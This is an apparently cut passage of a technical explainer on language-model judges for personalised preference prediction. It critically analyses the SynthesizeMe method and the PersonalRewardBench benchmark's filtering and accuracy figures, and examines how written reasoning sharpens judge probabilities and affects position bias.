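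**Selected examples.** The method then repeats the first stage with the persona in the prompt, again making ten attempts and keeping the set of examples that scores best on the checking pairs. The finished prompt contains the persona, earlier pairs with reasoning that led to the right verdict, and up to four more pairs without reasoning. Because the prompt is ordinary text, another model can use it without training.

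### Four prompts with different instructions

Besides the default judge and SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues tested a judge that receives demographic details and another that receives a list of remembered facts, modelled on ChatGPT's memory feature. The prompts also differ in ways unrelated to the user information they contain.

| Prompt | Information about the user | Instruction to the judge |
|---|---|---|
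| Default | None | Predict the person's choice and make one to three guesses about them |
| Demographic | Age, gender, employment status, education, marital status, country of birth, country of residence, religion | Pick the reply the user would most likely prefer, based on the profile, and rate your certainty from 1 to 100 |
| Memory | Insights that a model extracted from earlier conversations, one to five from each | Act as a personalised reward model and think carefully about what this user will like |
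| Persona | The synthesised persona, with selected examples in the full method | The same as for memory, with the persona in place of the list |

The demographic prompt, which Ryan and colleagues took from earlier work, differs the most from the default. It ends with the word "Answer" and opening brackets, so the model has to give the letter of its verdict without reasoning first. The model rates its certainty only after the verdict, so the rating can't affect it. Whether this judge does better or worse than the default, the difference is hard to attribute to the demographic details, because the chain of thought is also missing. If it does worse, for example, the details may be useless, or they may help too little to make up for the missing reasoning.

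The persona prompt leaves out the request for one to three guesses and the permission to be wrong. It tells the model that it is a personalised reward model for this user and should think carefully. This wording might change the verdicts even if the persona were empty. A gain over the default judge therefore combines the effects of the persona and the new wording, and could overstate or understate the persona's value.

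Comparing the persona and memory prompts avoids most of this problem, because their instructions are almost identical. The memory instruction even mentions a "user persona", although the prompt contains a list of facts instead. But the comparison only shows whether a persona works better than a list of facts, not how much either adds to a judge with no information about the user.

A more direct test would keep the persona prompt but give the judge another user's persona. If Jonas's persona improved the predictions for Marta as much as her own did, the improvement could not have come from information about Marta.

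## What the default judge scores on PersonalRewardBench, and what the score means

Ryan and colleagues scored the default judge on PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark they built from the recorded choices of 854 chatbot users. With the largest Llama model, the judge predicted the user's choice 56.69% of the time on the part taken from Chatbot Arena and 54.35% on the part taken from PRISM. Guessing would give 50%. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately removed pairs that judges found easy. (*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) has almost the same name but is a separate benchmark, with questions about the arts, lifestyle and society.)

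### Where the choices come from

The Arena part starts from 33,000 conversations by 13,383 users. In each conversation, the user voted between two replies. LMSYS, which ran the site, counted voters by internet address when it announced the data in *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023). If the user labels also come from addresses, one "user" could be several people in the same office, and their combined history might not describe any of them.

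For the PRISM research dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models. Participants saw up to four replies to their opening message and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100 (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). They then continued with the model they had rated highest and rated two replies from it at each turn.

Ryan and colleagues turned these ratings into preference pairs by pairing every reply in a turn with every other, then dropped pairs whose ratings were less than 10 points apart. If Marta had rated four replies 80, 74, 60 and 30, they would form six pairs. The first two replies are 6 points apart, so five pairs would remain.

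PRISM pairs are probably harder to predict than Arena pairs. PRISM's models had instructions to keep their replies under 50 words, so participants didn't face Marta's choice between a two-sentence reply and a four-hundred-word one. After the opening turn, both replies also came from the same model, which leaves a judge fewer differences to use.

### Three filters and two splits

Ryan and colleagues filtered both datasets in three steps:

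| After this step | Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Questions of taste | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Judges disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The original PRISM count is doubtful because Kirk and colleagues give 68,371 as the number of individual ratings, not pairs. The final number of PRISM users also varies between 720 and 723 within the SynthesizeMe paper, and only 723 is consistent with the total of 854 users.

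The first filter removed users who had made too few choices to provide both a history and a test. Most Arena users had voted only a few times, so the filter removed more than 12,000 of them.

For the second filter, GPT-4o-mini decided whether reasonable people could disagree about which reply was better. A request to sort seven numbers fails this test, while the Lisbon question would pass. The researchers labelled 100 Arena examples by hand to develop the prompt, and raised its accuracy from 77% to 83% by adding worked examples. About one decision in six was still wrong, so some pairs in the benchmark probably have a correct answer that depends little on taste.

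The third filter used five models as judges: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B. Each judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers removed the pairs on which all five agreed. They wanted to exclude pairs where one reply was nonsense and votes cast by mistake or as a joke.

PersonalRewardBench also divides its users into training, validation and test groups. The test group has 89 Arena users and 378 PRISM users. Only the last 30% of each user's pairs count towards the score, for both the default judge and the personalised methods. The median Arena user has seven pairs in total, so many users contribute only two or three to the test.

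### The default judge's scores

| Model | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.23% | 51.65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.70% | 52.80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.69% | 54.35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.41% | 55.14% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.74% | 56.32% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.22% | 56.22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.86% | 56.07% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.20% | 56.97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.25% | 56.66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.13% | 56.51% |

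The Qwen figures are averages of five runs, and the others come from one run each. On Arena, the scores range from 53.70% to 68.13%. On PRISM, every model scores between 51% and 57%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro does slightly worse than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Ryan and colleagues warn that the newest Gemini models may have been tuned on the Arena data, which had been public since 2023. That would explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scores almost five points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena but no higher on PRISM. But the pattern doesn't prove it, since a stronger model might also improve more on Arena because the replies there come from different models and vary more in length and quality.

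In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a default chain-of-thought judge on the same benchmark using Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 57.05% on Arena and 52.58% on PRISM. The PRISM score almost matches the original 52.80%, but the Arena score is more than three points above the original 53.70%, which illustrates how uncertain scores on such a small test are.

### Why the third filter pushes judges towards 50%

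Suppose 1,000 pairs reach the third filter. All five judges pick the user's choice on 500, all five pick the other reply on 100, and they disagree on the remaining 400. The table compares one of these five judges with an outside judge that took no part in the filtering. The numbers are invented.

| Pairs | Number | Filter judge correct | Outside judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five match the user | 500 | 500 | 470 |
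| All five contradict the user | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| The five disagree | 400 | 220 | 235 |
| Before the filter | 1,000 | 720 (72%) | 720 (72%) |
| After the filter | 400 | 220 (55%) | 235 (59%) |

Both judges score 72% before filtering. The filter removes 500 pairs that the filter judge got right and only 100 that it got wrong, so its score falls to 55% even though its judgments haven't changed. The outside judge got some of the 500 easy pairs wrong, and removing those mistakes leaves it four points above the filter judge, although the two are equally good.

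Ryan and colleagues don't make it entirely clear whether they removed pairs on which all five judges contradicted the user. They mention removing adversarial votes, but also describe the removed cases as "100% accurate". If the 100 pairs that all five judges got wrong stayed in, the filter judge would get 220 of 500 right, or 44%.

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini served as judges in the filtering and were also tested on the benchmark, so it probably understates their ability compared with Qwen3 or Gemini 2.5. The filtering lowers the other models' scores too, since language models tend to find the same pairs easy.

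The real counts give a rough upper limit on how much the third filter lowered the judge's score. The filter removed 66% of the Arena pairs that reached it and 37% of the PRISM pairs. If Llama-3.3-70B had judged every removed pair correctly and matched its published accuracy on the rest, it would have scored about 85% on Arena and 71% on PRISM before the filter. Its true scores must be lower if any of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

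Results from Zhang and colleagues may show the selection effect. With no information about the user, OpenAI's o3 scored 62.42% on a 15% sample of PRISM and 56.34% on the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the sample had gone through the filters. If it hadn't, the six-point difference is in the direction we would expect from the effect.

The filter may also favour personalised prompts over the default one. The pairs it keeps include disproportionately many that Llama-3.3-70B misjudges without information about the user. If a new prompt changes some of the model's verdicts, even for reasons unrelated to the user, those changes are more likely to correct mistakes than they would be on unfiltered pairs.

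### Verdicts in both orders

The Arena percentages suggest that the researchers also ran each test pair in both orders. The default judge's three Llama scores, 54.23%, 53.70% and 56.69%, correspond to 308, 305 and 322 correct verdicts out of 568. A random two-decimal percentage would have only about a 6% chance of matching a whole number out of 568, yet every Llama judge score on Arena does. The fine-tuned reward models' scores match whole numbers out of 284, which is half of 568.

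The simplest explanation is that the test contains 284 pairs. Reply order doesn't affect a reward model, so one result per pair is enough. A judge would need two runs per pair, one in each order, which makes 568 verdicts. The estimated size of the test set is also close to 284, since the last 30% comes to about 270 pairs if the 89 test users have a typical number. This is an inference from the published numbers, because Ryan and colleagues mention running both orders only for the filter.

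If it is right, position bias affects the score in a simple way. When a judge picks a different reply after the swap, one of its two verdicts must be correct and the other wrong, so the pair contributes exactly half. The overall score is therefore:

accuracy = (1 − f)a + f/2

Here f is the share of pairs on which swapping the replies changes the judge's pick, and a is its accuracy on the other pairs. A judge that always answers "First" has f = 1 and scores 50%. A judge with f = 0.5 and a = 63.4% scores 56.7%, and so does a judge that never changes its pick and has a = 56.7%. Their published scores would be the same, even though the judge with f = 0.5 is more accurate on the pairs where its pick doesn't change.

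The third filter probably increases f. If any of the five judges changed its pick after the swap, the ten judgments weren't unanimous, so the filter tends to keep pairs that are sensitive to order.

Counting both orders affects the confidence intervals as well. The interval for the default judge with Llama 70B is 56.69% ± 4.05 points, which is what 568 independent verdicts would give. But two verdicts on the same pair are rarely independent. If each pair scores 1, ½ or 0, the standard error, which measures how much the accuracy would vary between samples of pairs, is:

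standard error = √[(p(1 − p) − f/4) / 284]

Here p is the overall accuracy, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If no pick changes with the order, the second verdict adds no information, and the interval should be ±5.8 points. If 20% of picks change (f = 0.2), it should be ±5.1 points. The published width is correct only if about half the picks change.

Llama 70B would still be above chance in either case, though only just when f = 0. Llama 3B, at 54.23%, would no longer be clearly better than guessing, and the published interval for Llama 8B already includes 50%. Another problem on PRISM is that pairs from the same turn share replies. Marta's five pairs came from only four replies, so a judge that misreads one reply could get several pairs wrong.

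### Adding information about the user

Ryan and colleagues tested the default judge, the judges with user information and the fine-tuned reward models on the same pairs. "70B instruction" in the table means the smaller models wrote personas using an instruction optimised for the 70-billion-parameter model. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Arena 3B | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 3B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
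|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default judge | 54.23 | 53.70 | 56.69 | 51.65 | 52.80 | 54.35 |
| Demographic details | – | – | – | 54.95 | 54.06 | 53.89 |
| Memory | 52.29 | 58.10 | 57.57 | 50.86 | 54.17 | 54.20 |
| Persona | 50.88 | 57.39 | 53.70 | 51.12 | 53.66 | 53.84 |
| Examples | 53.17 | 55.11 | 61.97 | 51.70 | 54.93 | 57.76 |
| Persona and examples | 52.46 | 57.92 | 61.97 | 51.52 | 53.30 | 56.99 |
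| Persona, 70B instruction | 54.75 | 59.15 | – | 52.21 | 54.95 | – |
| Persona and examples, 70B instruction | 54.75 | 61.62 | – | 52.09 | 55.24 | – |
| Fine-tuned reward model | 69.01 | 68.31 | 71.48 | 61.66 | 64.29 | 63.50 |
| Reward model with persona | 69.01 | 67.25 | 72.18 | 61.53 | 63.11 | 64.03 |
| Reward model with persona and examples | 66.55 | 69.72 | 72.18 | 61.24 | 62.74 | 63.44 |

According to the abstract, SynthesizeMe improves the accuracy of a personalised judge by 4.4% on Chatbot Arena. This is the gain over the memory judge, from 57.57% to 61.97% with Llama 70B. The gain over the default judge, which scores 56.69%, is 5.28 points, or 30 more correct verdicts out of 568, the equivalent of 15 pairs. The paper's other headline figure, a gain of 3.41 points on PRISM, is measured against the default judge because it is the strongest of the simple baselines there.

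For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gain comes from the examples of earlier choices. It reaches 61.97% on Arena with examples alone, and adding a persona leaves the score unchanged. With only a persona, it scores three points below the default judge. The 8-billion-parameter model does benefit from personas, and its best version beats the default by 7.92 points. This model wasn't one of the filter judges, so its gain is some evidence that the filter doesn't fully explain the improvements. The smallest model barely improves with SynthesizeMe on either dataset.

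On PRISM, the judge given demographic details scores 3.3 points higher than the default with the 3B model and half a point lower with the 70B model, but it also answers without a chain of thought.

With other model families, Ryan and colleagues found that SynthesizeMe beat the default judge in 12 of 14 comparisons. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena, where personalisation lowered the score by 0.5 and 1.8 points respectively. Only the six Qwen comparisons had repeated runs, and three of those six gains were statistically significant. The intervals for the Qwen models measure variation between runs, not how much the scores would change with a different set of users.

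The wording of a persona can matter more than the user information behind it. Llama 70B scored 61.97% on Arena pairs when it judged with prompts it had written itself, but only 53.87%, below its default score, with prompts the 3B model had written from the same users' histories. GPT-4o-mini was far less sensitive, scoring 61.62% and 61.27%.

### A reward model fitted to everyone's choices

The largest improvement over the default judge comes from a method with no information about the individual. Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models as Bradley-Terry reward models on about 23,000 Arena pairs and 43,500 PRISM pairs. These models beat the default judge by 14.6 to 14.8 points on Arena and by 9.2 to 11.5 on PRISM, and they also beat every personalised judge in the table. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1, and their reward model beat a default judge with a chain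 of thought by 9 to 14 points.

The training data include the test users' own earlier choices, but Marta's aren't labelled as hers. The reward model might instead learn to recognise the style of the models whose replies users usually prefer, since both datasets draw on only about twenty models.

Once the reward models had fitted these shared tastes, information about the individual user added little. Adding SynthesizeMe prompts changed the score by between −2.5 and +1.4 points, and every change was within the margin of error. But only about 4,200 of the 23,000 Arena training pairs came with such a prompt, because most users had too little history, so the reward models had limited data for learning how to use a persona.

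Ryan and colleagues also tested three earlier methods, GPO, VPL and PAL, that learn a numerical representation of each user. The best of them reached 60.56% on Arena and 58.26% on PRISM, below every reward model in the table. This is partly due to differences in training data, since the ordinary reward models were trained on the unfiltered datasets, while methods that need each user's history can learn only from users who have one.

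Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained chatbots instead of predicting choices. They brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and had each talk with four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, one had a description of the user in its prompt, one was fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM preferences, and one was fine-tuned with a separate learned representation for each person. Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the one with individual representations had only a marginal advantage over the other.

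The gap of up to 15 points probably overstates how much fitting to the crowd would help on ordinary conversations. The third filter removed pairs that general-purpose judges got right, and it didn't use any fine-tuned reward models. On unfiltered pairs, the default judge would score higher, leaving less room for improvement.

Even so, the result means that a gain over the default judge doesn't by itself prove that a method has learned an individual user's preferences. Suppose Arena users generally dislike replies that open with a long disclaimer, but the default judge tends to pick them because they look careful. Marta's history includes two pairs in which she rejected a disclaimer. With these pairs in its prompt, the judge stops picking such replies and predicts her later choices better. But Jonas also rejected disclaimers, and his history would have improved the predictions for Marta just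 as much. The gain comes from a preference that Arena users generally share, so it doesn't show that the judge has learned anything specific to Marta.

The same problem affects another SynthesizeMe result. On Arena, Llama 70B's accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each earlier choice added to a user's history. The added choices show more of what that user likes, but also more of what people on the platform like. SynthesizeMe also dropped users with too few choices at each step, so the scores for long histories come from a different group of people. It found no similar rise on PRISM, and suggests that extra choices there mostly come from the same few conversations.

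### Giving the judge another user's history

Swapping Marta's history for another user's would test whether a gain depends on information about her, as would swapping her persona. Ryan and colleagues report no such swap for the judge's predictions.

The result of a swap can also mislead, as Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, found. Their task was sorting news articles into 15 categories, not predicting preferences. They attached a small trainable component to a fixed 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, so that it could use a summary of the user's earlier articles, and then varied the history:

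| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Articles from several other users, matched by category and text | 78.4% |
| None, with a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, removed only for the test | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Replacing the user's history with a random user's lowered the score by 10.1 points. Most of that drop came from the random user's articles being about different topics, so it is not strong evidence of personalisation. With the matched articles from other people, the score fell by only 0.9 points. The random history was also not a neutral replacement, because the model scored almost eight points lower with it than one trained to work without any history.

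For Marta, a random replacement might be the history of someone who only asks about Python. The judge could do worse simply because that history contains nothing about travel. A better replacement would come from someone who asks similar travel questions but chooses long, detailed replies. *Less Is Personal* (2026) describes such controls, ranging from replacing single records with similar content from other users to exchanging whole profiles.

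A test also needs users the model has not seen in training, and a baseline fitted to the crowd's preferences. When Romanova and colleagues tested users seen in training, the model scored 3.2 points higher with a user's own history than with a similar user's. For new users the difference was 0.65 points, with an interval that included zero. The model may partly have learned to recognise the training users by their histories instead of learning to use histories in general.

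*PRIME* (2025) used data on which replies persuade a particular user, and replaced that user's history with histories from other users at several levels of similarity. Every swap lowered performance, and the histories of similar users misled the model most. This suggests that the model had learned to distinguish between similar users, which is stronger evidence of personalisation than a loss from a random swap.

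Zhang and colleagues come closest to this control on PersonalRewardBench. Their trained judge scored 72.68% on Arena and 65.32% on PRISM with the user's own history. When it used only the histories of eight similar users and averaged the resulting scores, it reached 66.90% and 57.65%. The drop suggests that a person's own history contains something that similar people's histories don't. But they matched users on inferred preferences and not on the topics they had asked about, so differences in topic could still explain part of the drop.

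The Arena part of the benchmark has only 284 pairs, too few to detect a modest personal effect. In the news experiment, using the user's own history gave a 2.3-point advantage over the model trained without histories. The same gain on Arena would amount to six or seven pairs. The PRISM part appears to have about ten times as many test pairs, so it would be the better place to try the swap.

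## What written reasoning does to the verdict

Ryan and colleagues' default judge writes out its reasoning before it picks a reply. In the 2023 mathematics test, GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers when it first had to solve the problem itself, which supports that design. But a question of taste has no solution to work out, and experiments since 2022 suggest that reasoning helps less there. They also show that reasoning makes a judge far more certain, whether or not its accuracy improves.

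### Labels that came out too certain

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic ran into this problem in *Constitutional AI*, where they trained a harmless chatbot using a language model instead of people to judge which of two replies was more harmful. They showed the model a conversation, two replies marked (A) and (B), and a principle for choosing between them, such as which reply a wise and polite person would be more likely to give. They then used the model's probabilities for the two letters, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, as labels for training a reward model.

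These graded labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that replies given a 70% chance of being better were better about 70% of the time.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" tested adding "Let's think step-by-step" to the judge's prompt. On 438 test comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, reasoning made the larger models clearly more accurate. But the models usually stated in their reasoning which option was better, so the probabilities they then gave were close to 0 or 1 and no longer well calibrated. Chatbots trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses.

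Such labels cause trouble in Bradley-Terry training because they push the scores of the two replies far apart. A label of 60% pulls the scores towards a gap of 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. A label of 98% pulls them towards a gap of 3.9, and a label of 100% keeps pushing them apart, since a wider gap always lowers the loss. When humans label the pair, people like Marta and Jonas choose differently, so their choices pull the scores in opposite directions and the gap settles somewhere in between. A judge that labels the pair once, with near certainty, provides no opposing label to narrow the gap.

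Bai and colleagues solved this by clamping the labels, which means moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it. With a range of 40% to 60%, a label of 98% becomes 60% and a label of 3% becomes 40%. They chose this range because it improved the results more than a range of 20% to 80%, which helped only slightly. They describe both improvements as qualitative and give no measurements.

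Clamping limits the damage but does not restore the lost information. The label is 60% whether one reply is far better than the other or only slightly better but the reasoning firmly favored it. Bai and colleagues mention that they could have recovered graded labels by sampling several chains of thought for each pair, which would have taken more compute.

Their comparison also changed both the model and whether it reasoned. The labels without reasoning came from a model with no preference training, while those with reasoning came from a model already trained to be helpful, which was used because it wrote better chains of thought. That training alone could have made the probabilities more extreme.

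### A small gain in agreement with people

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) measured how much reasoning improves a model's agreement with human labels. They used PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, to choose between summaries of Reddit posts and between chatbot replies. For the replies, the human labels recorded either which was more helpful or which was less harmful.

Their version of reasoning took two calls to the model. In the first, the model explained which text was better. In the second, the researchers added that explanation to the prompt and read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They ran every pair in both orders, averaged the probabilities, and counted how often the more probable answer matched the human label.

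| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short instruction, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instruction | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instruction, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instruction, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed instruction, two examples, with reasoning | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

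With the short instruction, reasoning raised agreement by 1.2 to 1.4 points. With the detailed one, it added 0.6 points on summaries and almost nothing on the other two tasks. When the prompt also contained two worked examples, reasoning lowered agreement on harmlessness by 2.4 points. The paper's introduction says that reasoning "consistently improves alignment", but the results support that only for summaries.

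Part of the gain may come from the criteria in the reasoning prompt rather than from the reasoning itself. For summaries, the request for an explanation listed coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality as things to consider, while the short instruction included no such criteria. That would explain why reasoning added less to a detailed instruction.

Lee and colleagues also sampled several explanations for each pair and averaged the resulting probabilities, which lowered agreement. Bai and colleagues had found a small improvement from averaging over five chains of thought. The two teams used different models and kinds of questions, so it isn't clear which result would hold for predicting users' choices.

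### How a slight leaning becomes near certainty

Wang and colleagues call the loss of graded probabilities "sharpening". Suppose a judge that answers without reasoning gives the long Lisbon reply 60% and the brief one 40%. If the same judge reasons first, it could write many different arguments. Suppose that 60% of them are about meals, tickets and the weather, and end with the judge giving the long reply 98%. The other 40% are about how short the user's message is, and end with the judge giving the long reply only 2%. Averaged over all these arguments, the long reply still gets about 60%:

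0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.596

But the judge writes only one argument, so the researcher sees either 98% or 2% and can't tell from either number that the judge was nearly undecided. Real judges won't follow this pattern exactly, because good reasoning can also change the average, for example by exposing a mistake in one of the replies.

Relying on a single argument is also a problem when the researcher only needs a verdict, because the argument can lead to the less likely one. If 60% of users prefer the long reply, a judge that always picks it is right 60% of the time. A judge that samples one argument picks the long reply in 60% of runs and the brief one in 40%, so its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Greedy decoding makes the judge write the same argument every time, but it chooses one token at a time, so that argument could still be one of the 40% that favor the brief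 reply.

Sharpening also makes position bias harder to correct. Without reasoning, the judge might give the long reply a 90% chance of being preferred when it comes second and 45% when it comes first. These verdicts conflict, but their average of 67.5% still favours the long reply. With reasoning, the two values might be 98% and 2%, which average to 50% and favour neither reply.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect as the standard deviation of the judgment distribution, with the possible verdicts placed on a scale from 0 to 1. On this scale, a 60–40 split between two verdicts has a standard deviation of 0.49 and a 98–2 split has 0.14. These are the averages for judges choosing between two replies:

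| Judge and benchmark | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.065 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.114 | 0.012 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.318 | 0.215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.331 | 0.186 |

Reasoning also reduced the spread when the judges gave scores instead of choosing a reply. GPT-4o was already very certain on RewardBench without reasoning. If all its judgments had the same spread, 0.065 would correspond to a probability of about 99.6% for one verdict. Most RewardBench pairs have a clearly better reply. A judge would probably be less certain about a closer pair, such as the two Lisbon replies, so reasoning could reduce its uncertainty more.

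### Four judges with and without reasoning

Wang and colleagues tested whether sharpening reduces accuracy in GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, the last of which was trained specifically for judging. They adapted the 2023 judge prompt and made a second version without the request for an explanation.

They also compared taking a judge's most probable verdict or score, as greedy decoding does, with taking the mean of its judgment distribution. If a judge gives a reply a score of 7 with 60% probability and 8 with 40%, the first method gives 7 and the second gives 7.4. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

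When the judges scored replies and the researchers used the mean, leaving out the reasoning gave higher accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. These cases aren't independent, since they combine the same four judges, two scoring formats and five sets of pairs. GPT-4o was an exception when it scored each reply separately, doing better with reasoning on three of the five sets.

The default judge chooses between two replies rather than scoring them, and reasoning usually helped in that format. The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench. For "Top verdict", the researchers took the more probable verdict for each order of the replies and combined the two, counting a contradiction as a tie worth half a point. For "Mean", they averaged the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict.

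| Judge | Top verdict, with reasoning | Top verdict, without | Mean, with reasoning | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 | 58.9 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.3 | 53.8 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 59.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B lost ten points without reasoning, while GPT-4o gained 1.3. Wang and colleagues argue that comparing two replies in one prompt is harder than scoring one, and that for a small model the benefit of working through the comparison outweighs the loss from sharpening.

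Averaging the probabilities first made every judge more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B gained 9.7 points without reasoning and 5.3 with it, while GPT-4o gained 0.8 without and 0.2 with. The smaller gains with reasoning fit the mechanism above, because near-certain verdicts leave little to average. But Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B gained more with reasoning (7.6 and 10.1 points) than without it (5.3 and 0.6), so sharpening can't be the whole explanation.

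Some of the small judges' difficulty may come from having to answer with the symbols ">" and "<" instead of words. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B without reasoning scored 33.4%, even with the mean. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the judge must have been responding to the quality of the replies but often choosing the wrong symbol. Small models might do better with the default judge's "First" and "Second".

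The benefit of reasoning also depended on the type of question. With the mean, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on mathematics and coding pairs was 78.3% with reasoning and 64.6% without. On ordinary chat pairs, it was 90.5% with reasoning and 93.0% without, but on a harder set of chat pairs, reasoning raised accuracy from 44.1% to 50.0%. These results suggest that much of reasoning's benefit on RewardBench comes from questions with a correct answer, though they don't show that reasoning is useless for everyday questions.

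On MT-Bench, reasoning made GPT-4o's choices more accurate but its probabilities worse. Its accuracy on the unanimous comparisons was 87.3% with reasoning and 85.9% without. Wang and colleagues also calculated the squared error of its probabilities on all 1,814 comparisons, including those on which people disagreed. If 60% of voters prefer a reply and the judge gives it a probability of 100%, the squared error is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. GPT-4o's average error was 0.136 with reasoning and 0.101 without.

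The second measure is closer to the default judge's situation. A judge with no information about Marta can't know which reply she will choose, but it could estimate what share of users would choose each one. On the 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human votes, GPT-4o's judgments tended to be more spread out when the voters disagreed, but the correlation was weak, at 0.27 without reasoning and 0.19 with it.

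For small models, Wang and colleagues recommend scoring each reply separately, without reasoning, and comparing the mean scores. Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% on RewardBench this way, about five points more than its best result when choosing between two replies. The default judge, when run on the same Llama model, therefore uses the two-reply format, in which small judges are weak and depend on reasoning.

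It is unclear how far these findings apply to individual users. Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt for each format, didn't optimise it, and measured accuracy on pairs with an agreed answer. Ryan and colleagues' results on PRISM suggest that reasoning may help less with personal preferences. There, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.3 points higher than the default judge when it received demographic details and answered without reasoning first. On RewardBench, the same model had scored ten points lower without reasoning. Either the demographic details made up for a large drop on PRISM, or leaving out the reasoning did little harm there.

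### Reasoning and consistency

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judges without human labels in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had 13 models compare every pair of answers in both orders. They measured the share of pairs on which the verdict didn't reverse when the answers swapped places. To detect circular verdicts, they also counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all of them to form a consistent ranking.

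The six answers in the easy set came from models of very different strength, while the six in the hard set all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only slightly. Even the most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to reverse its verdict when the answers were swapped on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 22% and 57%. These rates include cases where the judge called a tie in only one of the two orders.

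The judges normally had to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. When Feng and colleagues told them to give only the verdict, most became less consistent on both sets. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B became 52% less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3 and a few others stayed the same or improved. Feng and colleagues conclude that the strongest models can do without written reasoning. But even with reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed to reverse its verdict on 47% of hard pairs, against 41% for Qwen3-30B, so it may also have had less consistency to lose.

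These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that reasoning makes severe position bias more common. Both could be right, because Feng and colleagues counted how often the verdict changes when the replies switch order, while Wang and colleagues measured how much the probability changes. Without reasoning, a judge might give the long reply a probability of 55% in one order and 45% in the other, which changes the verdict but moves the probability by only 10 points. With reasoning, the verdict might change less often, but when it does, the probability could go from 98% to 2%.

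A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that always picked the longer reply would get a perfect score on both of Feng and colleagues' measures and be wrong about Marta every time. Across the 13 models, the more consistent judges made fewer errors on a benchmark with known answers (rank correlation 0.89). But that correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show that making one judge more consistent will also make it more accurate.

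Feng and colleagues also tested whether judges change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next. They had the judge write one list of criteria for each question and use it for all 15 pairs. This reduced the two kinds of inconsistency by 16% and 11%. The default judge could similarly make its guesses about the user before seeing the replies. It would then have to decide from Marta's message alone whether she was in a hurry. The guess might still be wrong, but the judge couldn't adjust it to suit whichever reply looked better.

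For comparison, Feng and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to judge a sample of the pairs, with a different student judging each order of the two replies. When the order was swapped, the verdicts failed to reverse on 15% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones. The researchers treat this as evidence that human judgments are unreliable, but two students who prefer different replies would produce inconsistent verdicts even if each of them always chose the same reply.

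### Models trained to reason

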